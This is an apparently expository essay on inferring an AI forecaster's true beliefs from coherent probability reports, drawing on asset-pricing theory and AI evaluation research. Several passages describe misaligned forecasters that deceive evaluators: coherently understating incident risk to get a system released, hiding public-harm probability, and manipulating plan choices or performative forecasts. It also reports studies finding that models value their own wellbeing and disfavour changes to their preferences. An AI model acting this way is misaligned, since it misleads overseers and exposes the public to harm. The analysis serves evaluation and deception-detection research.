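We can apply state weights to the forecaster that gave probabilities for D, a deployment this year, and R, a serious incident. Suppose it gives both atoms that include an incident a weight of one half:

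| Atom | Belief | Weight | Belief × weight | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and R | 0.32 | ½ | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| D without R | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| R without D | 0.08 | ½ | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The products add to 0.80, so dividing each by 0.80 gives the reports. The forecaster now reports P(R) as 0.25 instead of 0.40, and P(R given D) as 0.20 / 0.55 = 0.364 instead of 0.533. All fourteen of its answers still come from a single distribution, so the arbitrage profit is zero. A developer that cancels the release if P(R given D) is above 0.50 would now go ahead with it.

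The weights don't depend on deployment, but P(D) still falls from 0.60 to 0.55 because most of the incidents follow deployments. P(D given R) stays at 0.80 because both incident atoms shrink in the same proportion. An evaluator who knew that the weights depended only on R could therefore trust the reported P(D given R), but the evaluator can't learn from the reports what the weights depend on.

An investor could have these weights without being confused or dishonest. Suppose it owns a company that cleans up after AI incidents, so it will be twice as rich if one happens. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich. If the investor pays p for a small ticket on R, it has a 40 percent chance of gaining 1 − p dollars, each worth half as much to it, and a 60 percent chance of losing p dollars at full value. The expected gain and loss balance when 0.20(1 − p)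 = 0.60p, which gives p = 0.25.

We can turn any belief into any report by dividing the report by the belief in each atom and using the results as weights. For example, weights of 0.78, 0.89, 3.13 and 0.78 turn the forecaster's beliefs into a report of 0.25 for every atom. The only limit is that positive weights cannot make an impossible atom possible or a possible one impossible. If we know nothing else about the weights, a coherent set of reports is therefore compatible with every belief that treats the same atoms as possible.

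### Asking people who have something at stake

Statisticians met this problem when they tried to find out what experts believe. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed it in a 1988 paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. It compares three ways of paying an expert to reveal a probability:

- Lotteries: the expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance, and we adjust the chance until the expert doesn't care which they get.
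- Scoring rules: the expert states a probability and receives a payment that depends on its accuracy.
- Promissory notes: the expert names a price for a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.

If every dollar is worth the same to the expert, the lottery, the scoring rule and the note all reveal the expert's true probability. If extra dollars become less valuable as the expert gets richer, the lottery still works as long as the expert has no other stake in the event. Under the same conditions, the scoring rule and the note work only approximately, and their error vanishes as the payments shrink towards zero. If the value of a dollar varies and the expert also has a stake in the event, all three methods can give the wrong probability.

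This is a serious limitation of the Brier score, which is supposed to reward honesty because it is strictly proper. Suppose we charge the owner of the clean-up company a small fine proportional to its squared error. If it reports q, its expected loss in value is proportional to 0.40 × ½ × (1 − q)² + 0.60 × q². This is smallest at q = 0.25, so the owner does best by reporting 0.25 even though it believes the probability is 0.40.

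We could correct the report if we knew how much money the expert would have in each outcome and how much they would value having more. Nau and McCardle think that learning both is usually impractical, if not impossible. They also note, following Kadane and Winkler, that experts often have a large financial or reputational stake in the events we most want their opinion on.

Trading makes beliefs even harder to see. Suppose the clean-up owner gives R a probability of 0.40, while a trader with no stake in incidents gives it 0.25. Both consider 25 cents a fair price for a small ticket on R, so they have no reason to trade, and an observer would think they agreed. In a market where people can trade claims on every atom, they keep trading until their risk-neutral probabilities are equal, however much their beliefs differ. Kadane and Winkler called this result "startling and unreasonable".

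Nau and McCardle find it neither unnatural nor a problem, because the risk-neutral probabilities already contain what anyone needs to know to trade with these people. That answer is fair for someone pricing an asset or hedging a risk, but it doesn't help a developer deciding whether to release a system. The developer needs to know how likely an incident is, not what someone would pay for a contract that pays a dollar if one happens.

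Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the ambiguity can arise even without an outside stake. Their example, adapted here to R, uses two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if there is no incident and 200 yen if there is one. Someone who gives R a probability of 0.40 and values every dollar equally will consider 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if R happens. If the bets are settled in yen after the outcome is known, the same person will consider 0.25 yen fair for a ticket that pays 1 yen, because each yen will be worth only half as much if there is an incident. Both sets of bets are coherent. To know which set matches the person's belief, we have to know which currency has the same value to them whether or not there is an incident, and we can't learn that from the bets they are willing to make.

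The way a person divides a budget among claims reveals more about their beliefs than a single set of prices does. Suppose a person has no other wealth, values money in the same way whatever happens, and values each extra dollar less than the last. If they choose to hold equal amounts in two atoms, an extra dollar is worth the same to them in both, so the ratio of the state prices must equal the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the atoms. Andrews suggests giving language models such budgets and using a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to test whether one set of beliefs and one way of valuing money can explain all the choices. But Andrews points out that a rational agent could value money differently in different outcomes, for example because it expects to need more in some of them. If we allow for this, we can no longer separate the agent's beliefs from how much it values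 money in each outcome.

### Trying to recover beliefs from prices

Ross found conditions under which prices do reveal beliefs. The method compares the prices that claims would have in different starting states. Suppose the economy is always either calm or in crisis, and these are the prices of claims that pay $1 in a year's time:

| | Pays if calm next year | Pays if in crisis next year |
|---|---|---|
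| Calm now | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| In crisis now | 0.09 | 0.72 |

If the economy is calm now, the risk-neutral probability of a crisis next year is 0.18 / (0.81 + 0.18), or about 18 percent. To find the probability investors actually believe, Ross assumes that the value of a future dollar depends on the future state in the same way whatever the current state is. The current state matters only because we measure that value relative to a dollar today. Let a dollar in a crisis be worth w times a dollar in calm times. Removing this weight turns the top row into 0.81 and 0.18/w, and the bottom row into 0.09w and 0.72.

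Each row now contains probabilities multiplied by the same discount for waiting a year. Since the probabilities in each row must add up to 1, the two rows must have equal totals:

0.81 + 0.18/w = 0.09w + 0.72

The only positive solution is w = 2, which makes both totals 0.90. Dividing the top row by 0.90 gives a 90 percent chance that calm continues and a 10 percent chance of a crisis. The bottom row gives a 20 percent chance of recovery and an 80 percent chance that the crisis continues. So investors give a crisis a 10 percent chance, and the rest of the 18 percent comes from their greater need for money in a crisis.

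With more states, the equation becomes an eigenvector problem, and the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one positive solution, provided the economy can eventually get from any state to any other. The method works because its assumption leaves as many unknowns as prices. The example has four prices and four unknowns: one independent probability in each row, the weight w and the discount.

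In *Misspecified Recovery*, Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016) argue that the assumption is too strong. Suppose the true chance of going from calm to crisis is 5 percent, and investors pay a lot for protection against a crisis that takes them by surprise. The prices in the top row then imply that, for somebody who starts in calm times, a dollar in a crisis is worth about 4.2 times as much as a dollar in calm times. For somebody already in a crisis, it could still be worth only twice as much. The prices in the table would be the same, so Ross's method would still give 10 percent, double the true figure.

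Borovička and colleagues show that the recovered probabilities equal investors' beliefs only if the weights lack one component, which represents lasting changes in how investors value future money. Several standard models of asset prices include this component, and evidence from real prices suggests that it is large. If so, the recovered distribution partly reflects investors' attitude to long-term risk, and treating it as their belief could badly mislead us.

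Tests on market data also count against Ross's method. Jackwerth and Menner (2017), in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, applied it to the S&P 500 and found that the recovered probabilities didn't fit the returns that followed, even after they added economically reasonable restrictions. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops another of Ross's assumptions, that the chance of moving between any two states never changes. It needs prices for more future dates than there are states or, if a formula gives the weights, more dates than the formula has unknown parameters.

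Ross's method would not help much with a coherent language model, even if his assumption were true. An evaluator could ask for the probability of a crisis next year given calm now and given a crisis now. But the probabilities for each starting state would already add up to 1, so w = 1 would solve the equation and the method would return the reports unchanged. Ross proves the equivalent result for markets, where the recovered probabilities are just the risk-neutral ones if the interest rate is the same in every state. In the example, the information about w came from the interest rate, which was about 1 percent in calm times and 23 percent in a crisis. Probability reports contain nothing like an interest rate, so under Ross's method every coherent forecaster's reports would count as its beliefs.

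Tests of whether markets are efficient, meaning that prices reflect the available information, face a related difficulty. In an example from Nau and McCardle, a share costs $20 and will be worth either $36 or $12 next year, with equal probability. Its expected value is $24, a return of 20 percent, while a riskless bond returns 8 percent. The share may be too cheap, or the extra 12 percentage points may be a fair reward for risk. Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that every test of efficiency therefore also tests some theory of how much reward investors require. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

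An evaluator has the same problem when judging whether a forecaster's reports are honest. Suppose incidents happen in 40 percent of the cases where the forecaster reports a 25 percent chance. The evaluator can conclude that the forecasts were too low. But the forecaster may have sincerely believed 25 percent, or it may have believed 40 percent and given incidents a weight of one half. To tell which, the evaluator needs evidence about the weights or another way to find out what the forecaster believes.

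### Questions the evaluator didn't ask

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the report for every atom. Economists call a market complete if the prices of the traded assets determine all the state prices. Otherwise the market is incomplete, and many sets of state prices fit the asset prices equally well.

Suppose the forecaster reports 0.55 for D and 0.25 for R, as in the reweighted table, and the evaluator asks nothing else. The probability of "D and R" could then be anything from 0 to 0.25. If it is 0, no incident follows a deployment, and P(R given not D) is 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56. If it is 0.25, every incident follows a deployment, and P(R given D) is 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.45. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether the forecaster thinks deployment makes an incident more likely or less.

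One more well-chosen question is enough to complete this market. Asking about "not D" adds nothing, since the answer has to be 0.45. But if the forecaster reports 0.20 for "D and R", the evaluator can calculate the other eleven answers. For example, buying a ticket on R and selling one on "D and R" has the same payoff as a ticket on "R without D", so the answer for "R without D" must be 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. With ten yes-or-no events, however, there can be 1,024 atoms, and determining every probability would then take 1,023 independent questions.

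Nau and McCardle regard incomplete markets as normal. Keeping enough different securities trading would be impractical, and they think people often have no definite opinion to trade on. As evidence, they cite people's reluctance to make small bets with each other. A language model may likewise have no probability for "D and R" until somebody asks, and it can then give any number up to 0.25 without contradicting its earlier answers. A developer that calculated the risk of deployment from the first two reports would be supplying its own answer rather than the model's.

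Asking more questions narrows down what the forecaster would report, but it doesn't reveal the weights. Even in a complete market, all fourteen answers together determine only the last column of the earlier table, and infinitely many combinations of belief and weight could have produced that column.

### Possible events priced at zero

The asset-pricing theorem is slightly stricter than de Finetti's. A Dutch book must lose the forecaster money in every atom, but an arbitrage in Dybvig and Ross's sense only has to make the trader money in at least one atom and lose it in none. A trade that meets only the second condition is called a weak arbitrage.

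Suppose the forecaster reports 0.55 for D, 0.25 for R and 0.25 for "D and R". These reports are coherent, but they give "R without D" a probability of zero. A bettor can buy a ticket on R for 25 cents and sell one on "D and R" for 25 cents. Together the trades cost nothing, pay $1 if an incident happens without deployment, and break even otherwise. The bettor isn't certain to gain, so the arbitrage profit is zero and the forecaster passes the Dutch-book check. But it fails the stricter test, which requires every state price to be positive.

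The stricter test would catch a dogmatist that was certain of both deployment and an incident, since it would give away tickets on the other three atoms. But the dogmatist could pass by assigning 0.001 to each of those atoms and 0.997 to deployment with an incident, which would hardly improve its forecasts. The test can also fail sensible forecasters because of rounding. At the four decimal places that Andrews and Sarkar used, a model that assigns an atom a probability of 1 in 100,000 has to report zero. The evaluator must also decide which logically possible atoms could really happen, whereas a Dutch-book check needs only the logical relations between the questions.

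If all the weights are positive, a report of zero shows that the forecaster considers the atom impossible, because a positive weight cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. This holds only if the forecaster has some use for the money. Nobody would pay much for a ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct this year, however likely they thought that was, because no one would be left to collect.

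### No free lunch and the right price

If every price equalled the asset's true value, nobody could make easy money by trading. But prices can also be wrong when nobody can make easy money from them, so the absence of easy money doesn't show that prices are right.

Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, studied an extreme case. During the technology boom, the company 3Com sold some shares in its subsidiary Palm and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. Anybody who bought a 3Com share would therefore also receive Palm shares that together cost more than the 3Com share. The prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth less than nothing. To profit, a trader had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares and selling them. Borrowing them was expensive or impossible, so the contradiction persisted. Chicago Booth's summary of the research,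 which has the same title, notes that such violations of the law of one price are rare.

Even when traders can both buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one, the trade may be too risky. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will gain 5,000 marks when the contracts end, but first has to deposit 6,500 marks with the exchanges. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before then, the trader has to pay another 5,000. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, although the original reasoning was correct.

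This matters more because most professional arbitrageurs trade with other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny model an asset whose price equals its true value, minus the effect of some traders' excessive pessimism, plus whatever arbitrageurs invest. Suppose the asset is worth 100, pessimism takes off 30, and arbitrageurs invest all the 20 they have, so the price is 90. Pessimism then deepens to 50. If each 1 percent loss leaves arbitrageurs with 2 percent less money, because their investors also withdraw funds, the price falls to 54 and arbitrageurs have only 4 left to invest. Anyone who bought at 54 and held until the price returned to 100 would nearly double their money. Arbitrage is therefore weakest when prices are furthest from true value, because the arbitrageurs who recognize the opportunity have lost most of their funds.

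In this model the price is wrong but doesn't have to contradict any other price. That is closer to a coherent forecaster with false beliefs, whereas the prices of 3Com and Palm resemble the forecasts of someone who gives R a lower probability than "D and R". A coherence check would never find the coherent forecaster's errors, but it would find the contradiction immediately, because the evaluator bets only on paper and doesn't have to deposit money or borrow shares.

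### A forecaster with nothing to lose

Markets have some ways of correcting bad prices that a language model lacks. Nau and McCardle argue that people learn to behave coherently because arbitrageurs take money from those who don't. Traders pick up rules of thumb, and the rules that lose money tend to disappear. This pressure doesn't always correct prices, as the case of 3Com and Palm showed. A language model loses no money when its answers are incoherent, so any coherence it has must come from its training or the way it computes its answers.

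Traders can also improve prices that are consistent but wrong. Someone with good evidence that an incident is more likely than the market price implies can buy tickets on R, which pushes the price up. A market price may therefore include information from many people who have risked money on it. An evaluator who treats a model's reports as prices gets the consistency of a well-functioning market, but not the information that traders would have added.

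The analogy is also weaker because a language model has no wealth. Investors give outcomes different weights because they own things and need money more at some times than at others. A model doesn't have this reason to report anything but its beliefs, and its weights could all be 1. The theorems show that an evaluator can't confirm this from coherence, but they give no reason to think that a typical model's reports are distorted.

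Weights can also come from sources other than money. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on past cases using the Brier score, but counts errors half as heavily in cases where an incident happened, perhaps because the records of those cases are less reliable. A forecaster that believes R has a probability of 0.40 then gets its best expected score by reporting 0.25, just like the owner of the clean-up company. If the developer applies the same rule to every question about D and R, the best reports are exactly those in the reweighted table. Here the developer has distorted the forecasts unintentionally. A forecaster could also choose the same weights on purpose to influence the release decision.

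## Forecasters that are coherent but misaligned

A forecaster whose goal is to get the AI system released by the developer could give every incident half its proper weight, as the owner of the clean-up company did, and report P(R) as 0.25 instead of 0.40. Its reports would still be coherent, so a coherence check cannot distinguish it from a forecaster with an innocent reason for the same numbers, or from an honest one that thinks incidents are less likely.

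### Falsehoods outside the test

A forecaster that plays down incidents throughout changes most of its fourteen answers about D and R, so an evaluator who knew a few of the right answers might notice. But a forecaster can also mislead people without changing any of those answers.

The event "D and R" covers incidents that harm the public and incidents that damage only the developer's own systems. Suppose the forecaster believes that deployment followed by public harm has probability 0.24 and that deployment followed by a purely internal incident has probability 0.08. It could report 0.04 and 0.28. Both pairs add up to 0.32, so every answer about D and R still matches its beliefs. But if the developer asks how likely the system is to harm the public once deployed, the forecaster will answer 0.04 / 0.60, or about 7 percent, although it believes the probability is 0.24 / 0.60, or 40 percent.

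A forecaster can do this with any finite set of questions, because it can divide the probability of each atom among more specific outcomes in any way. The false division does no harm until someone relies on it, but evaluators usually test a system before other people use it, and those people will ask questions the evaluators didn't think of. Adding the question about public harm to the test wouldn't expose the lie, because any answer between 0 and 0.32 is coherent with the rest.

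### Forecasts that change what they predict

A misaligned forecaster may not need to say anything false. Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will fail. If it gives a 5 percent chance, few withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 5 percent. If it gives an 80 percent chance, many withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 80 percent. Both forecasts are coherent if the forecaster gives survival the remaining probability. Both are also correct and honest, because each matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have read it. A forecaster that wants the bank to survive will publish 5 percent, and one that wants a rival to buy it cheaply will publish 80 percent.

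Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p of a bank run and the run then happens with probability

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is correct when the part after the first minus sign is zero, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent.

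A forecaster that cares only about accuracy can prefer one correct forecast to another, because a correct forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is lower, and so better, when p is close to 0 or 1. In our first example, the score is 0.0475 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.16 for the 80 percent one, so the forecaster would rather save the bank. If the alarming forecast were 98 percent instead of 80, its score would be 0.0196, and the forecaster would rather ruin the bank.

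In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) warns that scoring a powerful AI in this way could reward it for making the world more predictable. In the worst case, that incentive could threaten human survival, since "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

The best-scoring forecast is often incorrect. In the newspaper example, announcing a run with certainty makes one 94.6 percent likely, for an expected Brier score of 0.054. The correct forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have a worse expected score, 0.09, so a forecaster that optimized only its score would exaggerate the danger and cause the run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The Brier score's usual guarantee of honesty fails here because it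 assumes that the report doesn't affect the event's probability. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, but constructs a class of scores that avoids the problem within a simple model.

A forecaster can also produce a harmful forecast without aiming to. Suppose a developer repeatedly publishes forecasts, sees how often bank runs follow, and moves the next forecasts to that frequency. The forecasts end up correct, but which correct forecast they reach depends on where they started. In the newspaper example, forecasts that start at 50 percent fall to 10 percent, and forecasts that start at 70 percent rise to 90 percent. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude from a forecast of 90 percent that the forecaster was aiming for a bank run.

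Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, hope to use powerful models safely by having them only predict. They assume that such a model makes each prediction as good as possible and doesn't choose early predictions to make later ones easier. This would rule out some long-term manipulation, but the model could still forecast either 5 or 80 percent for our bank, since both are correct once published.

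### Removing the forecaster's choice

One remedy is to ask for forecasts conditional on the action that a forecast might prompt. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of an epidemic. If the forecast is for many cases, the government imposes social distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is for few cases, the government does nothing and cases rise. Neither forecast comes true, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

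The evaluator could ask how likely the bank is to fail if most depositors withdraw their money, and how likely it is to fail if they don't. The right answers don't depend on the published forecast, as long as the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals and nothing else influences both withdrawals and failure.

A forecaster can also manipulate decisions that are based on its conditional forecasts. Hudson describes an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to a developer choosing between two safety plans. Plan A has a 50 percent chance of working and plan B has a 25 percent chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens under the chosen plan, and higher scores are better. If it reports honestly, the developer chooses A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20 percent chance, the developer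 chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's failure is easier to predict. The reports are coherent, and nobody discovers the lie because the developer never tries plan A.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. If a forecaster makes the developer choose a more predictable plan, its competitors' scores rise too, so it gains nothing. Hudson proves that, with a suitable decision rule, the developer then gets the plan it prefers. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. A forecaster that wants plan A to fail for some other reason might accept a worse score.

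Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tries to remove the choice by having the forecaster report a range calculated by a fixed rule. Some researchers had suggested asking how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that somebody will read it, so the answer would describe a situation that won't occur.

For yes-or-no events, and given an assumption about how people respond to ranges, this range runs from the probability without a forecast to the correct forecast we would reach by repeatedly publishing and correcting. If the newspaper's bank had a 20 percent chance of a run without a forecast, the range would be 10 to 20 percent. The rule leaves the forecaster no choice of answer, but it relies on the forecaster's own estimates of how people would react to each answer, and a misaligned forecaster could lie about those estimates.

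### Anchor questions

Coherence tests are more useful for detecting lies when they include anchor questions, whose answers or probabilities the evaluator already knows. Suppose the evaluator knows from the developer's plans and from records of similar systems that P(D) = 0.60 and P(R given D) = 0.533. The probability of "D and R" is 0.60 × 0.533 = 0.32. The probability of an incident without deployment is at most 0.40, because that is the probability that deployment doesn't happen. A coherent forecaster that agrees with both anchors must therefore give R a probability between 0.32 and 0.32 + 0.40 = 0.72.

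This excludes the report of 0.25, because the forecaster would have to either get an anchor question wrong, which the evaluator would notice, or contradict itself. But it can still understate the risk by reporting 0.32 instead of the 0.40 it believes. That report implies that an incident cannot happen without deployment. This may be absurd, but it is coherent with both anchors.

A further anchor can narrow the range. If the evaluator knows P(R given not D) is between 0.10 and 0.30, P(R) must be between 0.36 and 0.44. If the evaluator knows it is exactly 0.20, P(R) must be 0.40, and the evaluator could have calculated this without asking the forecaster. Anchors are therefore most useful when the evaluator knows enough to catch a serious lie but not enough to answer the question alone.

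The questions used to test a forecaster also have to be connected to the question that matters. A forecaster could answer a thousand chemistry questions correctly and still report any probability for R without contradicting itself. Knowing P(D) alone would not rule out any value of P(R) either.

A wrong anchor can make an honest forecaster look dishonest. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly believes that P(R given D) is 0.70. The lowest acceptable value for P(R) is then 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, so the evaluator would reject the honest answer of 0.40. An evaluation simulator would pass, because it answers as the evaluator would and so agrees with the mistaken anchor. A well-informed forecaster may also have good reasons to disagree with an anchor based on past frequencies, so the evaluator should investigate a disagreement before calling it a lie.

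### The cost of a consistent falsehood

To make a false forecast coherent, a forecaster usually has to change other forecasts as well. Let N be a near-miss during internal testing, and suppose the forecaster believes that incidents are much more likely after one. If it wants to report 0.25 for R, it can do so in at least two ways:

| | P(N) | P(R given N) | P(R given not N) | P(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
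| What it believes | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Understate the chance of a near-miss | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Understate the danger after a near-miss | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

An evaluator who has read the testing records may know that the probability of a near-miss is above 25 percent. One who has studied past incidents may know that near-misses are more dangerous than the last row implies. Someone who knows both can reject both stories. Asking more linked questions therefore helps only if the answers eventually conflict with something the evaluator knows, since otherwise they just add detail to the false story.

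Unpredictable questions make lying harder because the forecaster cannot prepare just a few answers. Adding N to D and R raises the number of atoms from four to eight and the number of events from 14 to 254. To be ready for a question about any of these events, a dishonest forecaster needs a false probability for each atom, or a rule for computing one.

Separate sessions, in which the model cannot see its earlier answers, also make it harder to improvise a consistent lie. If the model chose at random among ten equally attractive false values for P(R) in each session, it would give the same value in three sessions only 1 percent of the time. An honest model with stable beliefs would give the same value each time.

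But a capable forecaster may overcome these difficulties easily. All its sessions use the same model, so they can arrive at the same false table without communicating. Calculating answers from a false table takes no more arithmetic than from a true one, so the forecaster's only extra work is to produce the false numbers and keep track of what it really believes. If models become better at calculating coherent forecasts, they will probably also become better at calculating coherent false forecasts.

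In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) think that asking a model about a claim in several wordings is often enough to learn what it believes in a given context. But they caution that if the model is maintaining a lie in that context, its answers may be unreliable however often the evaluator rephrases the question.

### Contradictions without dishonesty

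A failed check is evidence of dishonesty only if dishonest forecasters fail more often than honest ones. Honest models also contradict themselves, because their answers vary at random and are affected by irrelevant details in the prompt, so a failed check alone doesn't show that a forecaster was lying.

Suppose 10 of 100 forecasters are dishonest. If 60 percent of the honest ones and 80 percent of the dishonest ones fail a coherence check, there are 54 + 8 = 62 failures, and only 13 percent of them come from dishonest forecasters. Now suppose the dishonest ones deliberately keep their answers consistent, so only 20 percent of them fail. There are then 56 failures, of which 2, or less than 4 percent, come from dishonest forecasters, so a forecaster that fails the check is less likely to be dishonest than one picked at random.

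Repeating a question can reveal how much of a contradiction is random. If the contradiction persists, the wording may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. The effect was weaker when they told it only to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini would contradict itself with and without that prompt, but it wouldn't be lying in either case.

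Role-play causes a similar difficulty. In one scenario from the MASK lying benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played an agent who tells the president that a facility is secure. Its reply described the agent's posture and voice, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that it was writing fiction. When they told the model to stop role-playing and asked who it was, it almost always answered that it was Gemini. An author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, and the same may be true of a model in this situation.

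A model can deliberately give a wrong answer and be open about doing so. In another test, a user claimed that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a biological weapon, and asked the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter. An evaluator who looked only at the letter would have thought the model was trying to deceive the user.

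### Do coherent values reveal real aims?

We can't tell from a forecaster's probabilities alone whether it would rather see the bank survive or fail, so some researchers try to measure models' preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices, which means giving every outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number.

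Larger models' choices fitted better. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced them in less than 1 percent.

Some of these coherent preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to be less favourable to outcomes in which their preferences changed substantially. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. But if the preferences are real aims, these models are both coherent and misaligned.

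The absence of cycles in a model's choices is weak evidence that the model has an aim. A model that always chose whichever outcome came first in alphabetical order would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues also ran tests that this model would probably fail. For example, they found that the value larger models placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

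In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a different test. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should normally still prefer A after A is improved, so it should choose better versions at least as often as worse ones.

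When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they preferred the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. But when they compared each version with an unrelated outcome, their choices ranked the versions consistently in only 59.5 percent of cases. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Letting a model reason before answering improved consistency for five of the six models tested both ways, and raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 percent.

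These failures are less dramatic than they sound, because a series of seven versions fails if the model chooses any version even one time fewer than the version just below it. If each of the six steps between versions independently had a 92 percent chance of being in the right order, about 60 percent of the series would pass. By another measure, the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction.

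The test can also be too easy, because a model passes if it chooses all seven versions equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 percent, but its choices showed a statistically reliable response to the improvements less often than any other model's. That may be reasonable when an outcome is so good or bad that improving it makes no difference, but the model may also have ignored the changes.

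The two studies are therefore compatible. The models have rough preferences that help predict their choices, but small improvements can still shift those choices in the wrong direction. Andrews accordingly describes the strength of the original finding as contested. Two further studies suggest that the answers also depend on how researchers ask:

- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should want $10 to exchange the first for the second. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. This is only indirect evidence about the models' own aims, since the questions concerned somebody else's preferences.
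- *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares what models say they prefer with preferences inferred from their choices between uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better.

Even a stable preference may not affect what a model does outside the test that measured it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and used them to predict 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other models judged the work without being told what the sponsor had promised.

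When the models worked for an outcome they strongly preferred, the result beat their work for an outcome near the bottom of their ranking only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They were able to do better, since explicitly asking for more effort produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that high-ranked outcomes didn't motivate the models in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the models had no aims. A conscientious translator might do equally good work whichever charity received the money, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something generally harmful, their work beat work done with no promised outcome only 40.5 percent of the time.

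Ajayi and colleagues argue that an autonomous system must have both coherent and reasonable values before we can trust it, because otherwise we can infer little about its choices in one situation from its choices in another. A forecaster that consistently wanted banks to fail would be predictable but dangerous to the bank's depositors. One with incoherent values might publish the 5 percent forecast for one wording of a question and the 80 percent forecast for another.

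## What forecasts over time and resolved outcomes add

The checks so far compare answers a forecaster gives at about the same time. An evaluator who can wait also sees how the forecasts change as news arrives and how some questions resolve. Changes over time have their own coherence laws, but a forecaster working from a false table can obey those too. Tests against outcomes are much harder to pass with false forecasts, but outcomes are slow to collect, and a forecaster that knows nothing can pass some of these tests.

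### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

Suppose the developer will announce tomorrow whether it will deploy the system this year (D). If the answer is yes, the forecaster should raise its probability of a serious incident (R) from 0.40 to 0.533. If the answer is no, it should lower that probability to 0.20. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.40, which is today's forecast. If the average were 0.45, the forecaster would already expect its forecast to rise tomorrow, so it should raise it now.

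A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next forecast, given everything known so far, equals the current one. The forecaster may know that its forecast will move a lot tomorrow, but it can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

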